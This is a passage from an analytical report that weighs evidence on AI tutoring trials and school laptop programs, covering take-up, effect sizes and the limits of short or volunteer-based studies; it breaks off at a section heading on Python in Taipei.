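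Another experiment in the same school district comes closer to answering that. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-schoolers to practice software with or without AI support. The students with AI worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Some students, also chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly after a mistake before moving on. Those who had both this rule and the AI learned slightly more mathematics, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. The experiment was a single 50-minute session with a test a week later, so it measures what the tutor can do for students who are made to work with it, not what a year of optional help will achieve.

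### Getting students to use it

An obvious remedy for low use is to have someone encourage students. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI program that teaches reading and 355 elementary students in two districts. Every student was supposed to use the program for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and a lottery decided which students would also have a human helper in the room. The helpers, who were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other, didn't teach reading. They checked in with the children, encouraged them to keep going and sorted out technical problems.

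Without a helper, 61 percent of students in one district and 53 percent in the other opened the software at least once. Average use was 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second, while the software's maker says students need 30 minutes a week to begin to benefit. The programs ran for 14 to 31 weeks, and students typically used the software in four or five of those weeks. Students who used it were more likely to be good readers already and less likely to receive special education.

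Students with a helper read 71 percent more stories a week in one district and 80 percent more in the other. Because they started from so little, this was only an extra 1 minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second, or about 22 and 98 minutes over the whole program. The estimated effects on reading scores were slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a gain from so little extra time would be hard to detect in a sample this size. The trials therefore provide strong evidence about how much students used the program but almost none about whether it can teach reading. They also show why forecasters need to know the number of minutes behind a reported percentage increase in engagement.

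Susanna Loeb, who ran these trials with Robinson and heads a Stanford center on tutoring, said in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that the biggest finding so far is that "the take-up is very low". The maker of Amira, an AI reading tutor that several states have paid for, replied that earlier research shows AI tutoring can work when schools implement it well. Both statements can be true, but a seller can blame almost any poor result on poor implementation unless it also reports how many schools implement its product well.

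Some schools have gotten students to use older software. Khan Academy's *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us* describes a randomized trial, led by Oreopoulos, of Khan Academy without an AI tutor, with about 5,500 students in 74 schools. All of the schools had access to Khan Academy, and some also had a staff member in the computer lab whose job was to make sure that students used it for about an hour a week. Students in those schools scored 0.44 to 0.47 SD higher at the end of the year, according to Khan Academy. This is the clearest evidence that access and use are different things, because the comparison schools had the same software.

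The gain also seems too large for extra practice alone to explain. An hour a week is at most about 40 hours a year, so the gain per hour was at least 0.011 SD, more than twice the American average. An hour of well-organized practice may help more where ordinary lessons are weaker, or the lab staff may also have done some teaching. An American district that hired lab staff might not get the same result.

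Students may also use a tutor more if it suits them better. Jing Liu, who ran the Maryland experiment, also studied Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 middle-schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Students could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages, and teachers chose the problems. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which Barshay contrasts with the 5 percent or so who typically use such software as recommended. She also notes that only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week, the more common recommendation.

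In the same schools, with the same tutor, half the students reached the lower threshold of two problems a week, and 6 percent reached the higher one. The lower threshold would be the right one if two problems a week were enough to learn from. Students who did that much scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who did less, but the amount of practice was not randomly assigned. Liu's study gives reason to doubt that students will ignore every AI tutor, but not yet to expect higher scores.

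### The first version and the next one

Khan has accepted that his prediction has not come true so far. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat in 2026. He compared Khanmigo to a visitor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which a few will do and most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students are not good at asking questions. A student who doesn't understand a topic often doesn't know what to ask. Barshay's account of the Tennessee trial also has a simpler explanation. Many students first tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo, and most of them stopped using it when it responded with questions and hints.

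Khan later objected to people who took his comments to mean that AI tutoring had failed. He wrote that the first version, which students had to seek out, fell short, but that it did what it was designed to do for the students who engaged. The evidence from Tennessee fits this account, but it also fits a tutor that is no better than a page of hints, because a trial can't do much to confirm or refute a tool's value when few students use it. His 2023 prediction, though, was about every student, not only those who engage. Disappointing versions also can't show that AI tutoring in general has failed, since there will always be a newer version.

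Khan Academy has since tried to increase use by making the tutor harder to avoid. On January 29, 2026, while the trial was still running, it changed Khanmigo to open by itself shortly after a student loaded an exercise. In the Tennessee records, Oreopoulos and Low found that students were no more likely after the change to write to the tutor during an exercise or after a mistake, and those who wrote did not write more. This early test was a before-and-after comparison in one district, but it is evidence against the theory that students would use the tutor if it took one less click.

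In the full redesign, Khanmigo gives little more than a hint if a student asks for help before trying a problem. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem with the student. Khan Academy gave the new version to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended. Khan told Barshay that he also plans to give students credit for using the tutor after a mistake. That would very likely raise the number of chats, but students who only want the credit might type more bare answers, which would make the number of chats a worse measure of how much students are thinking.

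The published results for the new features are mostly Khan Academy's own product tests. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy compared versions of its tutor, Khanmigo, on how likely students were to get the next problem right without help. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent work raised that likelihood by 3.4 percent, in a test that covered 608,000 conversations. Offering a short review of earlier skills raised it by 2.7 percent. Also giving Khanmigo the text of the student's conversations from the previous 24 hours raised an automated rating of students' active reasoning in their chats by about 5 percent. Khan Academy added interactive diagrams in August 2026, and its *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* reports early signs of more engagement.

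These tests have very large samples and can show that one version of a conversation teaches more than another, but they leave out students who never start a conversation. If the median student still ignores the tutor in 83 percent of the sessions with a mistake, a 3 percent improvement in the remaining sessions will hardly change the average. The tests also measure whether students get the next problem right within a minute, which is much easier than remembering the method months later.

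Most partner districts are now in their first school year with the redesigned tutor, so the first year-end test scores should arrive in the spring and summer of 2027. These scores can be compared with the figures from Tennessee.

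## Laptop results in small studies and in whole school systems

*Learning in One-to-One Laptop Environments* (Zheng, Warschauer and colleagues, 2016), a well-known review, covered 96 articles and dissertations from 2001 to 2015 and combined the test results of ten of them in a meta-analysis. Students in laptop programs scored on average 0.16 SD higher than comparison students, according to *One-to-One Laptop Initiatives Boost Student Scores, Researchers Find* (Doran and Herold, 2016). The gain was 0.20 SD in writing, 0.17 SD in mathematics and 0.15 SD in English. The 0.12 SD gain in reading was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 0.25 SD gain in science came from only two studies.

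An effect of 0.16 SD is larger than the median of 0.10 SD that Kraft found across education programs. Enthusiasts were delighted, as the title of THE Journal's *Sound the Trumpets!* (2016) suggests. Elliot Soloway, a computer scientist who had studied classroom technology for decades, told Doran and Herold that a study this definitive comes along every 20 years, and he predicted that schools would use it to justify buying laptops. Binbin Zheng, the lead author, was more careful, calling the gains "small but noteworthy" and saying that smaller classes and individual tutoring achieve more.

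Mark Warschauer, another co-author of the meta-analysis, had forecast in 2005 that laptops were unlikely to raise test scores. The larger studies that followed the meta-analysis mostly support his forecast, although the meta-analysis itself gave reason to think he had been too pessimistic.

### Why an average of early studies can run high

*1-to-1 Laptop Initiatives Boost Student Scores, Study Finds* (Herold, 2016) lists the ten studies. Two of them evaluated the same program, Time to Know, which combined laptops with digital lesson material. The list omits the Texas pilot, one of the larger American evaluations. *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2017) reports that the Texas evaluators found no effect on reading but gains in mathematics of 0.16 SD after two years and 0.20 SD after three. Including Texas might have raised the average for mathematics and lowered it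 for reading. Zheng and colleagues complained that too much of the research consisted of small case studies in one or a few schools.

Averaging such studies makes the result more precise, but it doesn't remove an error that most of them share. One likely error is that the schools volunteered. A school that hands out laptops years before its neighbors probably has a principal who wants them and teachers willing to rewrite their lessons, so its scores might have risen without the laptops. Even a perfect trial among such schools would measure the effect of laptops only in schools that volunteered, while a statewide program also includes schools that didn't ask for them.

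Schools in small projects also tend to get extra help, which may include training, technicians, an outside grant and frequent visits from researchers. The measured gain includes the effect of all this help. When a government buys laptops for a thousand schools, it may pay for little else.

The third reason is that striking results are easier to publish. A California study outside the pool of ten, which Hull and Duch call very small, followed 54 students with laptops. If its comparison group had been the same size, with no adjustment for earlier scores, the standard error (how far chance alone typically moves the result) would be about √(2/54) = 0.19 SD. Only a difference of about 0.38 SD or more would then pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals printed only statistically significant gains, the published average for studies of this size would exceed 0.38 SD even if laptops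 had no effect on learning. Journals do print some null results, and Zheng and colleagues searched dissertations to find more, but only one of the ten studies they pooled is a dissertation.

Bias may not explain all of the difference between early and later results. In 2003, students without a laptop program might have used a computer lab once a week, while by 2015 many such students had shared laptops at school and a computer at home. The same program would then add less, because the comparison students already had more access to computers.

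### Sweden

Håkan Fleischer, who wrote a doctoral thesis on one-to-one programs, told Science Norway that Swedish schools adopted them partly because of "almost over-the-top positive evaluations" from the United States. He thought those evaluations were superficial.

Economists at IFAU, a research institute under Sweden's employment ministry, later measured the results in 26 of the country's 290 municipalities. They asked schools when they had started giving each student a laptop or tablet, and linked the answers to national records of test scores and family background. Using difference-in-differences, they compared these schools with schools that had not yet started a program.

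*Hur påverkas studieprestationer i skolan av en dator per elev?* ("How does one computer per student affect achievement in school?"; Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark, 2019) covers about 50,000 students in grades 7 to 9 between 2008 and 2016. All started grade 7 at a school without a one-computer-per-student program, and about 15 percent got a device when their school introduced such a program. On average, the programs had no effect on national test results in Swedish, English or mathematics, or on admission to upper secondary school.

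Low use can't easily explain this. In a 2015 survey by Sweden's National Agency for Education, 66 percent of students in one-to-one schools said they used a computer, tablet or phone in most or all of their Swedish lessons, against 28 percent in other schools. In mathematics the figures were only 25 and 11 percent, so a supporter of school laptops could still argue that mathematics teachers had barely used them.

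In the second study, *Teaching, technology and test scores*, Hall and Lundin (2023) applied the same method to 56,862 younger students in 270 schools, who took national tests in grade 6. They estimated gains per semester of 0.004 SD in mathematics, 0.015 SD in Swedish and 0.002 SD in English, none distinguishable from zero in their preferred model. Students with a device had it for 2.5 semesters on average, so the total gain was about 0.01 SD in mathematics, 0.04 SD in Swedish and close to zero in English. The margin of error allows gains of up to about 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.08 SD in Swedish, at most about half the 0.16 SD in the meta-analysis.

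The standard version of the method understates the benefits of laptops if they build up over time, because schools that already have laptops serve as part of the comparison for schools that start later. When Hall and Lundin used a newer version that compares schools only with those that had no program, the estimated gain in mathematics rose to about 0.05 SD, with a range from −0.02 to 0.13 SD. This estimate is still not distinguishable from zero, but it is weaker evidence against a modest gain than the headline result is.

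The main weakness of both studies is that schools or municipalities chose when to start. Hall and Lundin checked for this by pretending that each program had begun one to four years earlier, and found no sign that scores in these schools had already been moving differently. Missing answers are another problem, because about 70 percent of the schools they contacted replied to the first survey and only about half could be followed to 2020. The studies also can't show what would happen without computers, since the comparison schools had good access to shared ones.

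The data for the younger students allow a rare test of whether extra support matters. Some schools got extra money for their devices, while others cut something else to pay for them. In schools with extra money, scores in Swedish rose by 0.029 SD per semester, or about 0.07 SD over 2.5 semesters. In schools without it, scores fell by an estimated 0.011 SD per semester. This pattern would be expected if part of the gain in well-funded projects comes from the funding. But only 129 schools answered the funding question, and the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

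### Catalonia

The regional government of Catalonia, in Spain, introduced its own laptop program for secondary schools. *Computers and students' achievement* (Mora, Escardíbul and Di Pietro, 2018) used records of all secondary students from 2009 to 2016 to compare successive year groups with and without the program within the same schools. Scores fell by 0.20 to 0.22 SD in Catalan, Spanish, English and mathematics, and they fell more for boys than for girls.

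A loss of 0.2 SD is very large for a school policy. It is about as large as the loss from permitting laptops in the West Point trial, which makes distraction a plausible cause. But Catalan schools were not assigned to the program by lottery, so Mora and colleagues adjusted for school characteristics that influenced which schools took part. If participating schools were getting weaker students each year in ways the records didn't capture, the estimate would count the resulting drop in scores as an effect of the laptops.

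The fall in Catalonia was nearly the same in all four subjects. Laptops probably replaced different activities in mathematics and English lessons, so one would expect the losses to differ. A uniform fall fits something that affects the whole school day, which could be distraction or a change in the students. The Swedish data rule out an average loss close to this size among the younger students. Catalonia is evidence that a program can go badly wrong, but it is a poor basis for predicting that most will.

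### Mooresville, North Carolina

The school district of Mooresville, a town near Charlotte, became the American success story for school laptops. Between 2008 and 2009 it gave a laptop to every student from fourth grade up. The New York Times reported in 2012 that 88 percent of students were proficient on state tests, up from 73 percent before the laptops. Hull and Duch then studied how much of the rise would have happened without the laptops.

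The researchers compared students in grades 4 to 8, about 2,000 a year in Mooresville, with students in neighboring counties from 2006 to 2013. As far as they could tell, none of the neighboring districts had its own large technology program. Barshay wrote in The Hechinger Report that test scores in the early years had risen about as much in the neighboring counties as in Mooresville. The newspaper's figures were correct, but much of the celebrated rise was not due to laptops.

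In the 2017 draft of the Mooresville study, the district's mathematics scores pulled ahead of neighboring districts' by 0.09 SD in 2010, 0.10 SD in 2011, 0.15 SD in 2012 and 0.17 SD in 2013. The version published a year later put the gain at 0.11 SD in the first years and 0.13 SD after four or five, according to *New Study Shows 1-to-1 Technology Improves Student Achievement in Math Over Time* (Genota, 2018). Reading showed no clear lasting gain. Barshay dates the first gains to 2012, which doesn't match the published 0.11 SD for the earlier years, so the timing of the benefit is less certain than its modest size.

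The estimated gain also depends on the statistical model. When Hull and Duch controlled for each student's score from the year before, the gain was slightly negative measured from 2008 and about 0.05 to 0.06 SD measured from 2007. They have a good reason to prefer the model without earlier scores, because a student's score from the year before already includes any effect the laptop had that year. In a version that followed the same students over time, the gain was about 0.25 SD, but Mooresville seemed to have been improving before the laptops arrived.

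The bigger problem is that the study covers only one district, so its estimate of the laptops' effect includes the effects of anything else that changed there at the same time. Mooresville reorganized its curriculum, trained its teachers, tried to improve relations between teachers and students, and laid off dozens of teachers during the recession. The superintendent, Stephen Mauney, told Genota that the change in how teachers taught had mattered most. Hull said of the program, "We know [it] worked. But it's hard to tell exactly why."

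Mooresville was also already known for its test scores, which makes it unlikely to be typical, so the 0.13 SD is a better guide to what a well-run program can achieve than to what a state should expect.

### Maine

Maine gave laptops to all its seventh- and eighth-graders and their teachers, so the results weren't inflated by using only schools that volunteered. But this also left no schools outside the program to compare with, at least in those grades, a problem that people on both sides of the argument have tended to ignore.

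Angus King, the governor who started the program, wanted every student to have internet access. According to a 2017 National Public Radio report, he imagined a history teacher telling a class to open their computers and watch an archaeologist explore the catacombs of Rome live. His vision was about what lessons would be like, and a school could achieve it without raising mathematics scores. The program cost about $12 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the state's education budget, and statewide test scores had not measurably risen after 15 years, according to the same report. Paul LePage, the governor in 2017, had called the program a "massive failure".

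Flat scores mean that the laptops had no effect only if scores would also have been flat without them. If scores would otherwise have fallen by 0.10 SD, the laptops helped by 0.10 SD, and if they would have risen by 0.10 SD, the laptops did harm. Maine's students, budgets and teachers could have changed a good deal over fifteen years, and the state replaced its test more than once, which makes scores hard to compare over time. LePage's argument has the same flaw as the early praise for Mooresville, which credited laptops with a rise that neighboring districts shared. Critics in Maine blamed laptops for flat scores without checking how scores had changed in neighboring states.

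The best evidence in the program's favor is no stronger. Hull and Duch report that evaluators found eighth-graders' writing scores were a third of a standard deviation higher two years after the laptops arrived than before. That is twice the average in the meta-analysis, and a gain is plausible because students use laptops for writing more than for anything else. But the evaluators compared Maine with its own past, and schools may have changed how they taught writing for reasons unrelated to the laptops.

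Maine's flat scores are evidence against a very large effect. If laptops had raised achievement by 0.5 SD, some other change would have had to cancel almost all of it. The scores provide little evidence about an effect of 0.03 SD, which might be worth 1 percent of the budget. A better test would compare Maine with nearby states on the national test they all take, although the margin of error would be wide with only one state in the program.

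### Which students gained

Supporters hoped that giving every child the same laptop would narrow the gap between richer and poorer students. Warschauer doubted this in 2005, and later evidence supports him.

Hall and Lundin split the younger Swedish students by whether at least one parent had studied beyond upper secondary school. The figures below come from their newer method, which compares students whose school introduced a program with students in schools that never did.

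| Grade 6 test | At least one parent with higher education | Neither parent with higher education |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.12 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Swedish | +0.10 SD | −0.04 SD |
| English | +0.08 SD | −0.01 SD |

Only the gains in mathematics and Swedish in the left-hand column are statistically significant; none of the results in the right-hand column are. The standard method shows a similar but much weaker pattern in Swedish and English, with gains of about 0.03 to 0.04 SD over 2.5 semesters for children of educated parents, and almost no gain in mathematics. The estimates for the other children are also too imprecise to rule out a real gain or loss of 0.10 SD. The better-off children therefore probably gained more, but how much more is unclear.

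According to IFAU's *A laptop for every child?* (2019), the average for all of the older Swedish students did not change, but children of less educated parents scored slightly worse in mathematics and fewer of them entered college-preparatory programs. Among younger students in schools with extra money, the gain in Swedish went mainly to children of educated parents.

Mooresville's results were mostly similar. Students poor enough for free school lunches showed no gain in mathematics, even though the district waived its $50 laptop fee and arranged cheaper internet for low-income families. Students in the next income band up, who qualified for reduced-price lunches, gained more than average in the later years. Hull and Duch had no explanation for this.

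Hall and Lundin suggest that students with less help at home may be more easily distracted by a laptop or less able to make use of it. This remains a guess, because nobody in these studies watched the students work. If it is right, a larger average effect could come with a larger gap between these students and their classmates.

### Three defenses of a disappointing result

When a program shows no average gain, its supporters usually say that the schools carried it out badly, the tests measured the wrong thing, or the researchers looked too soon. Any of these explanations can be true, and each has consequences that researchers can check.

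Bad implementation is the easiest explanation to believe, because programs with the same name differ so much. Mooresville began testing its network and training teachers a year before the first laptops arrived. Before the program, its students used a home computer for schoolwork on fewer than 3 days a month, and in the first full year this rose by more than 9 days. Lee County, also in North Carolina, had a one-to-one program too, but its students reported roughly as much computer use as those in the average district. Leslie Wilson runs a non-profit that advises schools on laptop programs. In 2016, when the news about laptops was good, she warned that schools should not expect them to raise achievement without plans for teaching, curriculum and training.

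The explanation fits Peru, where teachers in laptop schools barely used the machines more than other teachers did. It fits Sweden less well, because the programs there changed what happened in class but average scores hardly moved. It also doesn't justify forecasting larger gains for a whole system, because such a forecast has to account for how well ordinary schools carry out the program. If one district in five ran its program as well as Mooresville and gained 0.13 SD, and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.03 SD. A supporter who thinks more districts could do as well can test that by naming the necessary features in advance and comparing districts with and without them.

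When Zheng told Doran and Herold that test scores had gone up, she also said that standardized tests miss much of what students gain from laptops, and that she wanted better measures of creativity, independence and digital skills. Her criticism is reasonable, because most programs aim to make students better with computers and the Swedish studies did not measure that. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers often credited laptops with "21st-century skills" but rarely measured those skills against a comparison group.

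Where researchers have measured other outcomes, the gains have mostly been in using computers. In *Do children benefit from internet access?* (2019), Malamud, Cueto and colleagues gave randomly chosen children in Peru a laptop with fast internet at home. These children became better at using computers and the internet than children with no laptop, but did not improve significantly in mathematics or reading. An early evaluation of Peru's school laptops found some improvement in general reasoning after 15 months, but the later survey of laptop schools did not. The larger studies have also found no benefit in outcomes unrelated to standardized tests, including admission to upper secondary school in Sweden.

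The defense works for a program that promised computer skills but not for one that promised better mathematics. It would be more convincing if supporters chose the alternative measure before they saw the test results.

The third defense is that it is too early to tell. Its most serious advocate, Hull, told Education Week (2019) that schools "shouldn't necessarily give up on programs that have null findings in the short term". She thinks it may take more than a handful of years to judge a technology program, and that evaluators who stop after one or two may persuade schools to drop a program that was about to work. Teachers need time to learn new tools. In Mooresville, some teachers resisted at first, and Mauney said the district saw no significant change in scores until the end of the third year. Phone bans raise the same question, because scores or behavior may dip in the first year.

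But the published figures from Mooresville support only a mild version of the argument for waiting. The gain grew from 0.11 to 0.13 SD, so most of it was already there in the early years. The draft reported a larger rise, from 0.09 to 0.17 SD, which made waiting look much more worthwhile.

School internet access in Peru provides better evidence that gains can grow over several years. In *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Leah Lakdawala, Eduardo Nakasone and Kevin Kho (2023) studied public primary schools that got internet connections between 2007 and 2014. Because schools were connected in different years, they could compare scores before and after each connection with scores at schools still waiting. Mathematics scores rose moderately at first and the gain grew over the following years, so a study that ended after one year would have missed much of it.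 Schools took time to adapt, partly because they had to hire teachers with computer training. The government did not choose the schools by lottery, so the growth could partly reflect other improvements in schools that got connected early.

The laptop trial in Peru, which did use a lottery, found no effects after ten years. The laptop and internet programs both ran in Peruvian primary schools and overlapped in time, so time alone can't explain the difference. Two likely reasons are internet access and teachers' computer skills. Almost none of the schools in the early laptop evaluation had internet access. Schools with internet hired people who could use it, while teachers in the laptop schools were no more skilled with computers than teachers elsewhere. Results seem to improve with time when a school is adding whatever was missing at the start. If nothing else is changing, results in the fifth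 year will probably be similar to those in the first.

Uruguay's national laptop program has been studied over an even longer period. *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning* (De Melo, Machado and Miranda, 2014) found no effect on mathematics or reading in the first two years, though a supporter could argue that this was too soon to judge. *Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2020) looked at people who had been young enough to get a laptop and had since reached early adulthood. It found that the program had not led them to complete more schooling. The gap in computer access between public and private school students had closed, but the gap in schooling remained.

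## What short trials of AI tutors can predict

Many early laptop studies took place in schools that had volunteered and were getting extra help, and the gains mostly shrank when whole school systems bought laptops. Trials of AI tutors have the same weakness, and most are also very short. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 44 studies from a meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effects on learning. Thirty-one lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had only 35 to 37 students.

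A forecaster makes a transfer error by applying the gain from a short, supervised trial to ordinary schooling without allowing for what will be different there. The differences are usually of four kinds:

- Staff: a trial may put a helper in every school, or have an expert check every message from the AI. A school district will rarely pay for either.
- Time: researchers set aside sessions for the tutor, while in an ordinary school it competes with everything else on the timetable.
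- The comparison lesson: the gain depends on whether the other students got a good lesson, a page of hints or nothing at all.
- The test: gains look larger on questions that resemble the practice, and soon after it.

Whether a program seems to work can depend on the test. In Stanford's review of 52 studies, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an AI reading and writing program called Coursemojo. Sixth-graders who used it scored 10.5 points higher than similar students on a state reading test, but no better on NWEA MAP, another widely used test. In the 50-minute experiment by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, the students who learned slightly more with AI help did better on one question they had practiced, but not on the broader measure.

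The measured gain also depends on when students are tested. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. In standard deviations the gain fell less, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the later test were less spread out. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether gains from AI last for months.

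A transfer error can also make a forecast too low, because most of the trials below used models that AI companies have since replaced with better ones, and the teachers were new to using them. Short trials that found harm call for as much caution as those that found gains. For example, the experiment with unrestricted GPT-4 that critics often cite consisted of four 90-minute sessions.

### Two sigma and human tutoring

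Benjamin Bloom's 1984 result has influenced forecasts about AI tutors more than any trial of an AI tutor has. Bloom, an educational psychologist, compared ordinary classes of about 30 pupils with two alternatives. In the first, called mastery learning, classes of the same size took regular tests and corrected their mistakes before moving on. In the second, pupils worked the same way with a personal tutor. The average pupil in the mastery classes scored about 1 standard deviation above the average of the ordinary classes, and the average tutored pupil scored 2 above it, so about half of the gain didn't require a tutor.

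Bloom thought one-to-one tutoring was too expensive for most societies, and asked how schools could get the same results in groups. People who forecast a personal tutor for every child, as Sal Khan did in 2023, expect software to provide one. The paper on the Eedi trial described below starts from the premise that tutoring is the gold standard but costs too much for most students.

This argument depends on tutoring producing very large gains and on AI delivering it cheaply. Later research weakens the first part. Reviews that pool many trials of human tutoring put the average gain at about 0.3 SD, which moves a middle-ranked student to the 62nd percentile, while Bloom's 2 SD would move that student to the 98th. A gain of 0.3 SD is still large for a school program, and larger than almost any result for laptops. But if an AI tutor is half as effective as a human one, Bloom's figure predicts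 a gain of 1 SD and the later reviews predict 0.15 SD.

Predicting even 0.15 SD for an AI tutor means assuming that it shares the features that make human tutoring work. A human tutor expects the student at a set time and notices when they stop trying. Matthew Kraft told Education Week (2026) that a lasting relationship with a tutor can improve motivation, but that personalized learning can also succeed without one. He pointed to structured practice software, which shows promise where schools organize its use well. The average effect of human tutoring is a better starting point than two sigma, but AI's effect could be smaller or larger than that average.

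### Harvard and Eedi

The trial that looks most like Bloom's, published by Gregory Kestin and colleagues in 2025, took place in a Harvard physics course. Each of the 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks, one in class and the other at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, for which the instructors had written detailed prompts. Judging by tests taken right after the lessons, students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in class.

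The trial set a demanding comparison by testing the tutor against active learning, in which students solve problems together, rather than a lecture. Contractor and Reyes point out that students could choose how long to spend with the tutor, so the result reflects both the quality of the teaching and the time students spent. The instructors had also tailored the tutor to these two lessons. The trial is good evidence that a carefully built tutor can teach a physics lesson to motivated students, but poor evidence about how well it would work in the tenth week of a course, when the novelty has worn off and the tutor has no prompts written for the next topic.

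Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tested an AI tutor in five secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes the randomized trial, which included 165 students aged 13 to 15. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the student saw it.

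| Type of help | Corrected the mistake on the second try | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at correcting mistakes. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 percentage points, with a range from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no difference. Eedi claimed in a press release headline that supervised AI tutoring outperforms human-only support. That overstates the result, because the comparison rests on a single multiple-choice question soon after the chat. Eedi later called the findings "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, its announcement of a second trial.

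Eedi's tutors checked LearnLM's drafts before sending them, which makes this trial hard to apply to ordinary schools. The drafts were very accurate. Tutors sent 74.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and when they later reviewed the ones they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had had enough, and the most common reason for edits, at 44 percent, was to change the pace before the student became exasperated. In Tennessee, students used Khanmigo without anyone checking its questions first, and many students stopped writing to it. Eedi's tutors may have been removing the fault that matters most in unsupervised use.

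Eedi's second trial began in spring 2026 with 1,525 students in ten schools. It lasts 12 weeks and uses a standardized mathematics test, fixing two weaknesses of the first trial. It compares practice with recorded videos, human tutoring, and two versions of the AI tutor, one of which gets information about the student. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early December. Humans again check every AI message, so even a good result would not show how well the tutor works without human checks.

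One of Eedi's results has already shrunk. Its newsletter describes two trials that seem to concern its homework platform, not its AI tutor. In the successful trial, teachers used Eedi's data in class, for example by starting the next day's lesson with the homework question most students got wrong. The other trial found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, and only 33 percent of its teachers used Eedi in class at all.

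### Sierra Leone and Nigeria

The strongest case that an AI tutor can work in an ordinary classroom comes from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. In half of the classrooms, chosen at random, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode for two of their four weekly mathematics periods over eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms had their normal lessons.

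Scores rose by 0.258 SD more in the Gemini classrooms, averaged over all their students. The Gemini sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so this gain is on top of what students would have learned in those lessons. Many short trials don't account for this. Teachers ran about 15 hours of Gemini lessons on average, and 69 percent of students got at least the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. The researchers had expected much less use because students usually use voluntary education software very little, but students in Sierra Leone used Gemini because their teachers made it the lesson.

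The 0.258 SD gain is a weak basis for a forecast. Its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans in advance, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was 0.257 SD. In a trial of this size, a gain is statistically significant only if the estimate is above about 0.23 SD. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, any significant estimate of a gain would be more than twice that size. Without adjusting for earlier scores, the estimate was 0.216 SD and not significant, although the adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classrooms started with lower scores.

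The gain was also uneven. An appendix to *Teaching with Gemini* shows that seventh-graders with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than their comparison classes, while eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD. Only 16 of the classrooms were seventh-grade, so the split is rough, but it matters to a government planning to use the tutor in both grades. Stronger students gained more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started 1 SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Children of educated parents had a similar advantage in Sweden's laptop programs.

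Every school in the trial had a full-time monitor, which would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The monitors charged the devices, fixed technical problems and recorded missed lessons. They mostly stayed out of the classroom and did no teaching, but a school without one would probably get less than the 15 hours of use. If use fell to 5 hours and each hour still added the estimated 0.016 SD, the gain would be 0.08 SD, about the same as in Tennessee.

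The comparison lessons were also weak, with scores in the classrooms without Gemini rising by only 0.007 SD over the trial. The measurement is imprecise, but it suggests an hour with Gemini displaced very little learning. In a school system where students learn more from ordinary mathematics lessons, the same hour would bring a smaller net gain, or none.

The World Bank's program in Nigeria did not take time from regular lessons because it ran after school. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. First-year senior secondary students in Edo State practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4, in teacher-guided sessions over six weeks. Students selected for the program by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who were not selected.

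De Simone and colleagues explain in their abstract that the 0.31 SD gain comes from a test that mixed English with knowledge of AI and digital skills. The gain in English alone, the subject of the program, was 0.23 SD. Students who use a chatbot for six weeks will probably learn more about chatbots than students who don't. The comparison students also had no extra lessons, so the result combines the effects of Copilot, extra hours of English and a teacher's attention. An after-school English class without Copilot might have raised scores too. A government deciding whether to pay for the whole program can use either figure, but neither estimates how much the chatbot added.

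### Five months of Python in Taipei

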